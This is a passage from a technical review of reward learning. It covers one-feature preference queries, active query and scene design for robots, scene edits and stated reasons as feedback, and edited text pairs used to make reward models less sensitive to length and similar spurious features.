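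The number of one-feature contrasts grows much faster than the number of features. With three binary features, a designer can vary length while holding accuracy and confidence at any of four combinations of values. The same is true of the other two features, so there are 3 × 4 = 12 contrasts. With n binary features, there are n × 2^(n−1). Ten features give 5,120 contrasts, and collecting 100 answers for each contrast would take 512,000 answers.

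Nobody would collect all of these. If each feature adds the same amount to the reward whatever the others are, the features don't interact and one contrast per feature is enough, so ten features take 1,000 answers. The example of summaries and stories shows how this assumption can fail. A compromise is to allow interactions between two features but not more, which leaves 10 separate effects and 45 interactions to estimate. *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments* proposes a measure of interactions called the average marginal interaction effect. Its relative size doesn't depend on which value of each feature the analyst takes as the baseline, whereas the conventional measure's does.

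Changing many features at once can further reduce the number of comparisons needed. Suppose each of ten features adds 0.4 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, enough for a 60–40 preference when nothing else differs. A designer builds pairs of responses that differ in all ten features and randomly chooses which response has more of each. The response with more of a given feature then wins only about 58% of the time, because the other nine sometimes outweigh it. Detecting a 58% preference takes about 170 comparisons instead of 100, but the same 170 comparisons test all ten features.

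This design isolates causes only over many pairs, because the random directions make each feature independent of the other nine. The design suits invented candidates, whose attributes are entries in a table. It is much harder to write an answer that is accurate, long, hesitant and free of jargon while also controlling six other features.

### One-feature text pairs judged by people

Few studies have shown people pairs of texts that differ in one chosen feature. The closest match is an experiment in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), who used RATE's double rewriting to produce pairs that differ in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided the verdict. Bharadwaj and colleagues then compared these verdicts with the preferences of four reward models and three general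 language models acting as judges.

People chose the more flattering version about half the time, while the language models chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. On lists, they disagreed with people in only about 15% of pairs. The reward models usually preferred the version with a list, so people must usually have preferred it too. For these raters and questions, list formatting seems to be a cause of approval.

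With 100 verdicts per feature, each win rate has a standard error of about five percentage points, which is just small enough to detect a 60–40 preference. The edits also did not always isolate one feature. In one published example, the short answer says that exercise is good for the heart and muscles and reduces stress. The longer version also recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions the hormone cortisol. A rater could prefer it for the extra information or dislike it for the stiff wording, and neither would be a reaction to length alone.

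A second experiment deliberately changed length but left other features free to vary. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to compare legal documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality. The better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so these judgements could hardly separate quality from length. In a follow-up, they had the model write a longer version of the worse document. If the better document had 1,500 words and the worse one 1,000, they aimed for 2,000, which reversed the gap without changing its size.

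Twelve of the lawyers gave 300 new judgements on pairs they had already seen in their original form. The share that favoured the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If reversing the lengths only flips the sign of length's effect, length accounts for 13.3 points of the original 20.3-point lead over an even split, and quality for the other 7.0. The size of the drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 11.3 to 41.1 points. Yang and colleagues note that the longer documents may contain more useful analysis, and that rewriting may have changed the documents' quality in other ways. The lawyers' choices clearly depended on length or something that came with it, but this experiment doesn't show which.

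### Choosing the most informative question

Robotics researchers usually save answers by choosing each query in the light of earlier ones. They describe a trajectory by a list of features Φ, assume that its reward is w · Φ, and keep a probability distribution over the unknown weights w. After every answer, Bayes' rule raises the probability of weights that predicted it. The next query is the pair of trajectories A and B with the largest expected information gain,

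gain(A, B) = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and the average runs over the answers the person might give. The gain also equals the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if w were known. A query therefore scores highly when plausible weights make confident predictions that contradict each other. De Haan and colleagues used a similar idea when they queried an expert in the states where their policies disagreed.

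Suppose a learner considers two hypotheses equally likely: the rater wants accuracy, or the rater wants length. Either way, the rater picks the answer with more of the wanted feature 90% of the time and chooses at random if the answers have the same amount of it.

| Query | First option wins if the rater wants accuracy | First option wins if the rater wants length | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
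| Accurate and long, or inaccurate and short | 90% | 90% | 0 bits |
| Accurate and short, or inaccurate and long | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Padded or plain, equally accurate | 50% | 90% | 0.15 bits |

The learner will choose the second question, which changes two features. This works well if one of the hypotheses is true. But suppose the rater ignores accuracy and dislikes long answers. This rater will also tend to pick the short, accurate answer. After three such choices in a row, the learner assigns a 99.9% probability to the rater wanting accuracy. The one-feature query would have revealed the mistake, because the rater would keep picking the plain version and neither hypothesis predicts that.

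Information gain thus depends on the hypotheses the learner starts with. An informative query can distinguish between them without isolating a cause. If the right hypothesis is missing, the query can make the learner confident in a wrong one. Adding "dislikes length" to the hypotheses would fix the problem in this example, and the algorithm would then choose one-feature queries on its own once they became the best way to separate the remaining hypotheses.

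### Designing the scene

A robot can only ask about trajectories that are possible in its surroundings. If every route to a customer runs over asphalt, no pair of routes will show whether the customer minds asphalt. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes the scene as well as the trajectories, using two nested searches to build a query.

The inner search takes a scene as given. It samples many weight vectors from the current belief and keeps a few that point in very different directions. For each one, it computes the trajectory that would be best if those weights were true. It then calculates the information gain of every pair of trajectories and returns the pair with the highest gain. The outer search looks for a scene whose best pair is as informative as possible. It might turn a stretch of grass into gravel or move a laptop across a table. Running the inner search for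 every possible scene would take too long, so the outer search fits a statistical model to the scenes it has tried and uses it to pick promising new ones.

The two trajectories in a query usually differ in several features, since each is the best route for a different set of priorities. CRED is therefore closer to the second row of the table than to the third. It also needs a complete list of features in advance. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025), an earlier version of the work, explicitly assumes that the features are known and that the robot has to learn only their weights.

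Tung and colleagues tested CRED on ten simulated users in each of three tasks: landing a spacecraft, carrying coffee across a cluttered table, and delivering food through a street network. One baseline chose the most informative pair from trajectories produced by random actions. The other trained a policy on the average of the current belief and added random exploration. They scored each method by the correlation between the learned reward and the true one over a wide grid of feature values. CRED reached 0.998 for the spacecraft, 0.979 for the table and 0.906 for deliveries. It passed 0.95 within four queries on the spacecraft task and ten on the table task, while the average-belief baseline levelled off at around 0.6.

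Removing either search lowered performance or slowed learning. Random scenes were generally worse than chosen ones, except in the delivery task, where random trajectories in random scenes did about as well as CRED. This was partly because the trajectories didn't have to reach the customer, so they covered more combinations of terrain.

People found such aimless routes harder to compare. In a study with 25 participants, each person answered six queries per task with each method.

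| Median result | CRED | Random trajectories, random scenes | Average-belief policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true reward, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true reward, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| "Easy to choose", from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The differences in accuracy were all statistically significant except the one between CRED and random trajectories in the table task. Tung and colleagues told the participants to prefer keeping the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt, which gave them a true reward to compare against. The study therefore measured how well people can convey a known preference, not whether CRED can find out why they approve of something.

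### Asking about what earlier teaching missed

Robots often have some evidence before the first query, such as demonstrations of the task. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe in *Asking Smarter Questions* that people can't attend to everything while they teach. Someone guiding a robot arm that carries coffee may steer carefully around a laptop but forget about the person sitting beside it. The demonstrations then suggest that distance from the person doesn't matter, and a standard learner spends its first queries correcting that mistake.

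Their method uses earlier techniques to sort the features into three groups. For features that the demonstrations handled consistently, it keeps the weights and uncertainty that the robot inferred from the demonstrations. For neglected features, it discards those inferences and starts from a flat distribution over the weights. For features that a language model considers irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple, it uses a distribution concentrated near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so choosing queries by information gain automatically produces trajectories that differ in those features.

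Merker and colleagues tested this in two simulated kitchen and table scenes, each with four relevant features and four distractors. They covered every case in which the demonstrations neglected one or two of the relevant features, 20 in all. After five queries, the true reward of the trajectories that the robot ranked highest was on average 13.0% higher than with standard active learning, and after ten it was 11.3% higher. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

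The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it. The other features are then held fixed because the person ignores them, not because the designer has removed the differences. In simulation, these instructions helped at first, but when only one feature had been neglected, performance later declined. The robot could learn from the answers how the person felt about that feature, but not how much it mattered relative to the others.

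Twelve people then answered ten queries for each of two tasks, with and without the corrected starting belief and with and without the instructions. Both changes improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and each helped more with the other. The instructions also made the queries easier to answer, but participants did not clearly prefer having them, and one wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest.

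In this study, the researchers gave the method the correct grouping of features. A deployed robot would have to infer the grouping and could get it wrong. If the robot treats a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards good evidence and needs extra queries to recover. Treating a relevant feature as irrelevant is probably worse, because the robot then has little reason to query it.

### Asking for a reason

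A person who picks a large red box over a small blue one could care about size or colour. A designer could find out which by making more queries or by asking the person why. A reason such as "because it is larger" would answer the question immediately. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* uses such reasons to train a reward model, with a method called ReCouPLe.

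A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers ψ and the description of the task into another list, θ. A trainable network turns the trajectory into a list φ of the same length, and the reward is φ · θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

φ_reason = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ, φ_rest = φ − φ_reason.

The reward splits in the same way, into r_reason = φ_reason · θ and r_rest = φ_rest · θ. Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to r_reason alone, so the stated reason has to account for the choice. The stricter version adds a second loss, (r_rest(A) − r_rest(B))², which pushes the two trajectories towards equal r_rest. If size is the stated reason and the large red box leads by three points, one from size and two from colour, this loss is 4, and training reduces it by removing colour's contribution. A looser version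 only requires the reason to contribute more than the rest. A further term keeps r_reason from absorbing the entire reward.

The main test used simulated cubes. In each training task, the larger cube was always the same colour, and the preferred trajectory always handled it. The test swapped the cubes' colours. The table gives accuracy on the swapped pairs when the robot had to pick up the larger cube. Except in the first row, the models also trained on a second task, in which the larger cube had a different colour or the robot pushed it instead of picking it up.

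| Training signal | Input: object states | Input: camera images |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, one task | 54.0% | 16.7% |
| Comparisons, two tasks | 60.0% | 16.7% |
| Comparisons and reasons, without the split | 62.0% | 29.0% |
| ReCouPLe, stricter version | 82.0% | 70.7% |

The rise from 54.0% to 82.0% is an increase by a factor of about 1.5. Only adding the reasons to the training data helped little, so the split matters. But with four training tasks and object states as input, ReCouPLe scored 86.0% on pulling the larger cube, below the 90.7% scored by the model that had only comparisons.

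Reasons also made additional comparisons more useful. When the number of comparisons per task doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, ReCouPLe's accuracy on the picking task rose from 82.0% to 91.3%, while the other methods improved only slightly. Not every comparison needs a reason. Accuracy was still 78.3% when a quarter of the pairs had reasons.

These results depend on correct reasons, none of which came from people. In the cube tasks, a program attached "the cube is larger" to every comparison. The task description also mentioned the larger cube, which probably helped, because r_reason is proportional to ψ · θ in the formulas above. A reason whose direction is orthogonal to that of the task description can't contribute to the reward.

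People's reasons are less reliable. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared AI-written answers, and the researchers secretly swapped the chosen and rejected answers in four trials per person. Thirty-nine of them reported none of their swaps. Some then justified the answer they had rejected by pointing to its features. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so not every explanation was invented, but a reward model couldn't separate the invented ones from the rest.

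Even sincere reasons may be too vague to help. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) collected people's choices between answers and their written justifications. About half of the preference statements contained the word "because", and the rest mostly gave no explanation. The justifications mentioned helpfulness and correctness most often. A rater who likes long answers could honestly call them more helpful, and ReCouPLe would then reward whatever its network associates with helpfulness, which may well include length.

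One-feature queries can test people's stated reason for a choice before a developer relies on it. If people say they chose the red box for its size, the developer can show them two red boxes of different sizes, and then two boxes of the same size in different colours. A hundred answers to each query would be enough to notice a 60–40 preference for red that nobody had mentioned.

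## How can editing a trajectory or a scene isolate what a person cares about?

People who work beside a robot often correct it by moving its arm, without waiting for a preference query. Such a correction is also a comparison, since the person presumably prefers the new motion to the planned one, but it isn't designed to change only one feature. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, describe a person who drags a robot arm away from a laptop on a table. The drag also changes the arm's distance from the table edge, lengthens its path and alters its posture, and any of these changes could be what the person wanted.

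Suppose a cup stands right beside the laptop, and the person pulls the gripper back from 10 cm to 30 cm. The distances to the laptop and the cup both grow by 20 cm. A linear reward model that starts with zero weight on both distances will raise the two weights by the same amount. More drags in the same scene will keep the weights equal, because the two distances always change together, which is a complete failure of overlap. If somebody later moves the cup to the other end of the table, the robot will avoid it there too. Ngui and colleagues mention an earlier remedy that updates only the feature that changed most, but it can't choose between features that changed equally.

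A corrected motion may also be just an acceptable recovery from the robot's mistake, not the behaviour the person wanted all along, as Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) note in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*. Their study used 876 corrections from 120 people and treated each as a preference for the corrected motion over the planned one. It also added comparisons between moments before the person stepped in, assuming that the robot's behaviour had been getting worse. The corrected motions were most useful for inferring the goal, and the moments before the intervention helped to predict corrections. Using these earlier moments yields more comparisons from each correction, but two moments of a moving arm still differ in posture, position and much else.

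### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Ngui and colleagues propose having the robot replay the same movement while the person moves objects in the scene until the movement becomes acceptable. Posture and path length stay the same, so only the moved objects can explain why the movement became acceptable. CRED, the method of Tung and colleagues, also changes the scene, but an algorithm chooses the change and plans new trajectories to go with it.

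The new method, FERRET, extends the earlier FERL. In FERL, a person teaches a feature by moving the robot from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for instance from above the laptop to the far side of the table. A neural network assigns a number to every state along this "feature trace" and is trained with the Bradley–Terry model to make the number fall from start to finish. FERRET also accepts traces in which the arm repeats its motion and an object moves.

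The most successful version, the Relational model, describes a scene by one list of numbers per object. Each list r_o contains the gripper's position relative to the object, its distance, the object's type, and attributes such as "open" or "fragile". A small network g scores each list, and the model combines the scores into one feature:

φ = softplus(τ log Σ exp(g(r_o) / τ)), with τ = 0.5.

The part inside the brackets is a smooth version of the maximum. If the laptop scores 3 and the cup scores 0, the smooth maximum is 3.001, so the object that matters most almost entirely determines the result. The final step rescales the feature to between 0 and 1.

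Because the lists contain relative positions, moving the laptop 20 cm to the left changes the laptop's list in the same way as moving the gripper 20 cm to the right. Moving the laptop changes only that list, but moving the gripper changes the other objects' lists too.

Ngui and colleagues tested this with a laptop that the robot should avoid and a neighbouring cup that it could ignore. With robot corrections, every model they tried learned to avoid the area where both objects had stood. With scene edits that moved the laptop away, the Relational model learned something close to the true feature. Two graph neural networks, which have to learn the relations between objects, learned to avoid too wide an area, and FERL couldn't connect the feature to the laptop. The models therefore needed a suitable description of the scene as well as a better signal from the person.

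The Relational model succeeds partly because it uses only pairs made up of the gripper and one object, which prevents it from wrongly treating the laptop's distance from the cup as the cause. This restriction also limits the preferences it can represent. Ngui and colleagues motivate scene edits partly with preferences that a person can't express by moving the arm, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop. If both objects are on the table, the Relational model can't represent that preference either. The graph networks can, but none of the three tests covers such a case.

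In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. Ngui and colleagues added "no preference" traces with a closed cup and trained the models to give every state in them the same value. These traces work like ties, since they teach the model that distance from the laptop doesn't matter when the cup is closed. The graph networks had almost no error for the closed cup.

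Ngui and colleagues generated all the traces themselves and left a user study to future work. The results therefore show that a careful scene edit carries information that a drag lacks, but not whether ordinary people would make such edits. For example, someone who wants the laptop out of the way might well move the cup with it.

### Marking a change as irrelevant

A person can also judge a change that someone else has made. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical household robot that learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs in the factory and crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. The owner sees the crash but can't tell whether the mug's material, its location or the coffee table caused it. The paper's method has five steps.

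1. Show the person the failed run and ask for one demonstration of the task.
2. Change visual properties of the scene, such as an object's colour or shape, and run the policy again each time. Look for the smallest number of changes after which every action is close to the person's own.
3. Show the person this successful run beside the failed one.
4. Ask whether the changed property matters for the task.
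5. If it doesn't, copy the demonstration with every possible value of that property, and retrain the policy on the copies.

In steps 2 and 3, the algorithm finds out by experiment what changes the robot's behaviour. Step 4 relies on the person's answers, because only the person knows what should change it. Peng and colleagues use those answers to retrain a policy, but the same answers would also justify adding ties to a reward model's training data.

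In a pilot with five people and no edited runs, nobody picked out the relevant properties better than chance. Two participants included extra properties because they weren't sure what would affect the robot. The other three left out some relevant ones because they didn't imagine that, for example, the pan in front of them could have been another object.

The main study had 20 participants, who gave 240 responses across three simulated settings. They identified the property that caused a failure significantly more often when they saw an edited run (p < 0.001 in every setting). The benefit was largest in a tabletop task with 29 possible shapes and 81 colours, where guessing is hardest. When the changed property mattered for the task, participants recognised this 79% of the time.

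Peng and colleagues call the study's design between-subject, but they describe participants answering first without the edited run and then again with it. If so, part of the improvement could come from having a second try. Participants were also assigned goals, such as going to the blue object, so the 79% measures how well people apply a stated goal. It doesn't show that they can do the harder task of reporting which features influence their own approval.

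In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot queries the person in words instead of showing an edited trajectory. It first measures how much each feature varies across the person's demonstrations. If the distance to a laptop is nearly constant, the person was probably controlling that distance, but if it varies widely, they either didn't care about it or forgot about it. The robot then names the feature it is unsure of and asks for more demonstrations.

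Twelve people taught a real robot arm to carry a mug under three conditions: after the robot named the feature it had neglected, after they only watched it carry out what it had learned so far, and without guidance. After only watching, people often misidentified the neglected feature, much as in Peng and colleagues' pilot. When the robot named the feature, they overwhelmingly reported concentrating on it. Their new demonstrations then raised the normalised reward by 0.021, whereas it fell by 0.016 after watching and by 0.018 without guidance.

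Most of this gain came from giving the named feature more weight than the others when the algorithm used the demonstrations. Without that weighting, the reward fell by 0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. But the weighting relies on the person having attended to that feature, and only an explicit request gives good reason to expect that.

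### Edits made and judged by a language model

*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses AI models instead of people to label preferences. A language model compares two trajectories as lists of numbers, a vision-language model compares selected frames, and a set of logical rules combines the results into a preference label. Wang, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 20,000 human labels would cost $1,000 to $2,000 per task, compared with about $80 to $124 for the AI models.

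When one trajectory is clearly better than the other, the language model identifies the steps that made it better. It edits one of those steps to make the trajectory slightly worse, and may smooth two or three steps on either side. In one example, the robot hesitates briefly before grasping a cube. In another, it holds the cube too long before letting go. PRIMT discards large edits, then uses the language model to check whether the edited version is worse than the original. Only edits that pass enter the training data.

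For these pairs, training adds a second loss to the usual Bradley–Terry loss:

extra loss = Σ over edited steps of log(1 + exp(r(edited) − r(original))) + Σ over other steps of (r(original) − r(edited))².

The first sum rewards a gap in score where the edit was made, and the second penalises a gap anywhere else. If the edit is perfectly clean, so that only one step differs, the scores of all the other steps cancel in the comparison of the two totals. The ordinary loss then already equals the first sum and the second sum is zero, so the extra loss only gives the pair more weight.

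It made a large difference in practice. Wang and colleagues used R² to compare the learned rewards with each task's true reward. An R² of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and negative values are worse.

| Task | Edits and extra loss | Edits only | No edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Pick up an object | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Stack cubes | 0.78 | −1.31 | −2.28 |
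| Press a button | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Open a door | 0.64 | −1.19 | 0.15 |

The last two columns show that adding the edited trajectories as training pairs, without the extra loss, improved the match on three tasks and worsened it on two. With the extra loss, the match was better than without edits on all five. Wang and colleagues also found that removing either the edits or the extra loss clearly reduced how often the resulting policies succeeded at picking up an object and opening a door. A plausible reason the edits work better with the extra loss is that they are not very clean, so the ordinary loss can spread the blame over steps that merely shifted along with the edited one.

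PRIMT's edits mainly teach a reward model which moments matter. Every edit is supposed to make the trajectory worse, so the data contain no pairs that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the table's colour, and are rated equal. PRIMT also finds causes of a language model's approval rather than a person's. In *CHOP* (2026), a method for robot navigation, people choose between the recorded path and explicit alternatives.

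### Using edits to inspect a learned reward

In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) use edited trajectories to examine a reward that a model has already learned, somewhat as Reber and colleagues use rewritten text. They take a segment of a robot's run, go back to the segment's first state and choose different actions from there. A person then sees both versions with the average reward for each. If a car scores 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, the person can guess what the reward penalises.

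A reader would learn little from most alternative runs, so a tree search looks for informative ones. It prioritises runs that are short, plausible and similar to the original but have a very different reward. It also prioritises starting points where the policy strongly favours some actions over others, and avoids repeating earlier explanations.

The test used a small grid world where an agent rescues seven people from a burning building and can use a fire extinguisher. An algorithm had learned the reward from 1,000 expert demonstrations. A neural network stood in for a human reader of the explanations, receiving 46 features of each run, such as the average distance to the nearest person in danger. After training on 800 explanations, it predicted the rewards of runs it hadn't seen.

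Its predictions correlated with the learned reward at 0.60 at most, so they accounted for no more than 36% of the variation. Explanations from the tree search worked best, and randomly generated ones did much worse. Wehner and colleagues tried 30 ways of weighting the search criteria. The best one gave almost the maximum weight to both a large difference in reward and a close resemblance between the runs, which fits the logic of a one-feature query.

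A human reader might do better, because people know what a fire extinguisher is for, or worse, because they can't keep track of 46 features at once. Wehner and colleagues note that this reward was noisy and often differed between situations that looked alike, which would make it hard for anyone to understand.

### Impossible edits and edits that change too much

Wehner and colleagues change actions rather than states because an edited state might be unreachable by any sequence of actions. Their simulator computes the consequences of each new action, so every alternative run is possible under the simulator's physics. The method requires restoring an earlier state exactly, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible in a real setting such as a kitchen.

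PRIMT edits the recorded states and actions directly. Suppose an edit opens the gripper for one step while the arm is carrying a cube. A real cube would fall, but PRIMT leaves the rest of the trajectory unchanged, so the cube would keep moving with the gripper. Smoothing removes sudden jumps, and the other two checks test only the size of the edit and the language model's assessment of it. None of the three establishes that a robot could produce the motion.

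Letting the consequences of an edit play out creates the opposite problem. In a simulator, the cube falls and lands somewhere else, so the robot fails. A person who rejects that run probably objects to the failure and may have no opinion about the gripper. Similarly, the swerving car also gets closer to the next lane, and one pair of runs can't show whether the swerve or the closeness lowered the reward.

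Scene edits keep the robot's motion fixed, but an object's appearance can be tied to physical properties that the edit ignores. When the owner in Peng and colleagues' example marks a mug's material as irrelevant, the method keeps the demonstrated arm movements and changes only the picture. This works if the same grip can hold both a glass mug and a ceramic one. If glass is more slippery, the robot will drop the mug even if the owner is right that the material makes no difference to what they want.

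A planner can separate some of the features that a drag changes together. An arm with seven joints, for example, can often move its elbow while its gripper follows the same path. Other features are linked by definition. Path length L equals average speed v times duration T, so no edit can change one of them and leave the other two alone. If the reward is a·log L + b·log v + c·log T, we can substitute log L = log v + log T and get

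(a + b) log v + (a + c) log T.

People's choices can reveal a + b and a + c, but never a, b and c separately. A person who dislikes long paths (a = −1) will make the same choices as one who equally dislikes speed and duration (b = c = −1).

This ambiguity is harmless because both versions give the same score to every motion a robot could perform. But the laptop and the cup were together only because somebody had put them there, so a reward model that can't distinguish them will make mistakes as soon as one of them moves.

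## Does training on edited text make reward models track quality?

Developers can add two kinds of edited pair to a reward model's training data. In a winner pair, the versions differ in a causal feature, so one should score higher. For example, one of two equally long answers might contain a factual error. In a tie, the versions differ only in spurious features, such as padding that adds no information, so both should score the same.

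Winner pairs teach the model what to reward, but if the two answers are equally long, they don't discourage it from relying on length. Ties discourage this, but they contain no information about accuracy, and a reward model that gave every text the same score would fit them perfectly. Developers therefore combine ties with winner pairs or ordinary comparisons.

If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the usual loss for a tie is

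tie loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

The loss on a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two answers' scores are equal. It rises to 0.81 when the scores differ by one point and to 1.55 when they differ by three, whichever answer is ahead. Picking the winner of each tie at random gives the same loss on average, so developers can train on ties this way without changing the training code.

### Swapping answers between prompts

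Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM* ("robust reward model"), made both kinds of pair by mixing answers from different prompts, without rewriting any text. They reason that both answers in an ordinary comparison respond to the same prompt, so a reward model can do well while ignoring the prompt and relying only on features such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase, which they call artifacts.

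1. Shuffle the dataset twice, so that each prompt comes with its own two answers and four answers to other prompts.
2. Pair each of the prompt's own answers with each of the other four. This gives eight winner pairs, in which the prompt's own answer always wins, even if it lost the original comparison.
3. Pair the four unrelated answers with one another, which gives six ties.
4. Train an ordinary reward model on the original data and run it on a random half of the new pairs. Keep a pair only if the predicted probability is at least 0.2 away from the label, which is 1 or 0 for a winner pair and 0.5 for a tie.
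5. Train a new reward model on the original pairs and the ones that remain.

In the eight winner pairs, originally chosen and originally rejected answers appear equally often on the winning side, so a feature that depends only on the text, such as its length, can't predict the winner. Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 comparisons from eight public datasets, and in about 60% of them the chosen answer was longer. The final 2.4 million examples were much better balanced. Judging from these figures, about a third of the new pairs passed the filter in step 4, so the ordinary reward model's prediction was often far from the assigned label.

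They tested both models on RewardBench, a benchmark in which a reward model has to score the better of two answers higher.

| Part of RewardBench | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Chat Hard | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 84.2% |

Most of the gain came from the harder chat questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that accuracy on reasoning fell because artifacts matter less in mathematics and code.

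RRM also chose better answers than the ordinary reward model in best-of-N selection, where a policy writes N answers and the reward model picks one. With 64 answers per prompt, RRM's picks beat GPT-4's answers 62.8% of the time after adjusting for length, against 40.5% for the ordinary model's. RRM's picks were also shorter, averaging 1,770 characters instead of 2,992. Using RRM instead of the ordinary model to label data for DPO raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate from 33.5% to 52.5%. The unadjusted rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%, so the policy had mainly learned to win about as often with shorter answers.

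In another test, they planted a spurious feature by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen answers in the training data. They then added the phrase at random to candidate answers, and the ordinary reward model picked answers with the phrase more often than RRM did.

The ties contributed little to these results. Without them, the DPO policy's length-adjusted win rate was 51.7% instead of 52.5%, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, was slightly higher (8.44 against 8.31). The winner pairs must have produced most of the results, but a model can solve those by checking which answer is on topic. Staying on topic is part of quality, but a model can't learn from these pairs to tell a correct answer from an incorrect one on the same subject.

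### Rewriting one quality at a time

Researchers at Google DeepMind used a language model to write finer contrasts. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces their method, Crome ("causally robust reward modeling"). A revised version appeared under the same title at the ICLR conference (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026). Crome does the following for each original comparison.

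1. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the question and both answers and names five attributes that matter for judging an answer to that question.
2. For each attribute, Gemini rewrites the rejected answer to improve that attribute alone, and rewrites the chosen answer to make it worse. The result is ten winner pairs, in which the improved version beats the original and the original beats the degraded version.
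3. A language model checks whether each edit did what the instruction asked.
4. To make ties, the method takes two answers to the same question, original or edited, and attaches an unrelated question to them.
5. As in RRM, a filter keeps only the pairs on which an ordinary reward model is at least 0.2 away from the label.

The reward model then trains on everything together:

loss = Σ −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) + λ Σ tie loss.

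The first sum covers the original comparisons and the edited winner pairs, and the second covers the ties. The weight λ was 1 in the experiments. (Both versions of the paper print a minus sign before λ. That would push the scores of tied answers apart, which is the opposite of the stated aim.)

One published example starts from a request for a table of two potential causes of global warming. Gemini named accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the attributes. It reduced accuracy by writing that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter", reduced completeness by leaving the table's descriptions empty, and spoiled the format by turning the table into running text. Nine of the ten edits passed the check, and the one that failed was an attempt to make the rejected answer more concise.

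Some of these edits also changed length. The version without descriptions is much shorter than the original, and the more accurate version is longer because it explains how the gases trap heat. A reward model could fit both pairs by rewarding length. To discourage this, Crome also puts the same two versions under an unrelated question and labels them a tie, even though one is longer.

This only partly solves the problem, because a neural network can learn to reward length only when an answer is on topic. Srivastava and colleagues describe a similar outcome for bullet points, where the ties teach a reward model that wrongly rewards them to do so only when the content is relevant to the question. But reward models mostly score relevant answers, and the bias could survive among those. Labeling a plain and a padded answer to the same question as a tie would address it directly.

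### Where Crome's gains come from

Srivastava and colleagues trained their models on about 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. After filtering, the added pairs brought the total to about 3.5 times that number. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for reward models that read both answers together, averaged over three training runs.

| | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
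| Chat Hard | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

The abstract of the 2025 version reports gains over RRM of up to 5.4 points on average and 13.2 points on safety. The 2026 version lowers these to 5.3 and 12.4, which are means over three runs. The larger figures match a single training run that the later version also reports. RRM did worse on safety than the ordinary reward model in these experiments, so Crome's safety gain over the ordinary model was smaller, at 9.7 points.

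The lead also depends on the type of model. It shrinks to 2.0 points for Bradley–Terry reward models, which score each answer separately, and with these models Crome trails RRM by 3.3 points on Chat Hard. With Qwen2.5-7B as the starting model, Crome leads by 1.1 points when the model reads both answers together and by 2.6 when it scores them separately.

To find out which pairs mattered, Srivastava and colleagues kept the winner pairs and varied the ties. They also tested each version on reWordBench, which alters RewardBench's questions and answers in ways that mostly preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing them or adding stray punctuation. The table gives each version's lead over RRM in percentage points.

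| Ties added to the winner pairs | RewardBench average | Chat Hard | Safety | reWordBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | −7.0 | +13.5 | +9.2 |
| Unrelated question | +5.4 | +0.7 | +13.2 | +8.1 |
| Paraphrased answer | +3.3 | −7.6 | +13.6 | +9.9 |
| Rejected answer rewritten to match the chosen answer's quality | +3.4 | −5.3 | +13.8 | +12.5 |
| Both unrelated questions and rewritten answers | +4.6 | −1.1 | +13.4 | +11.3 |

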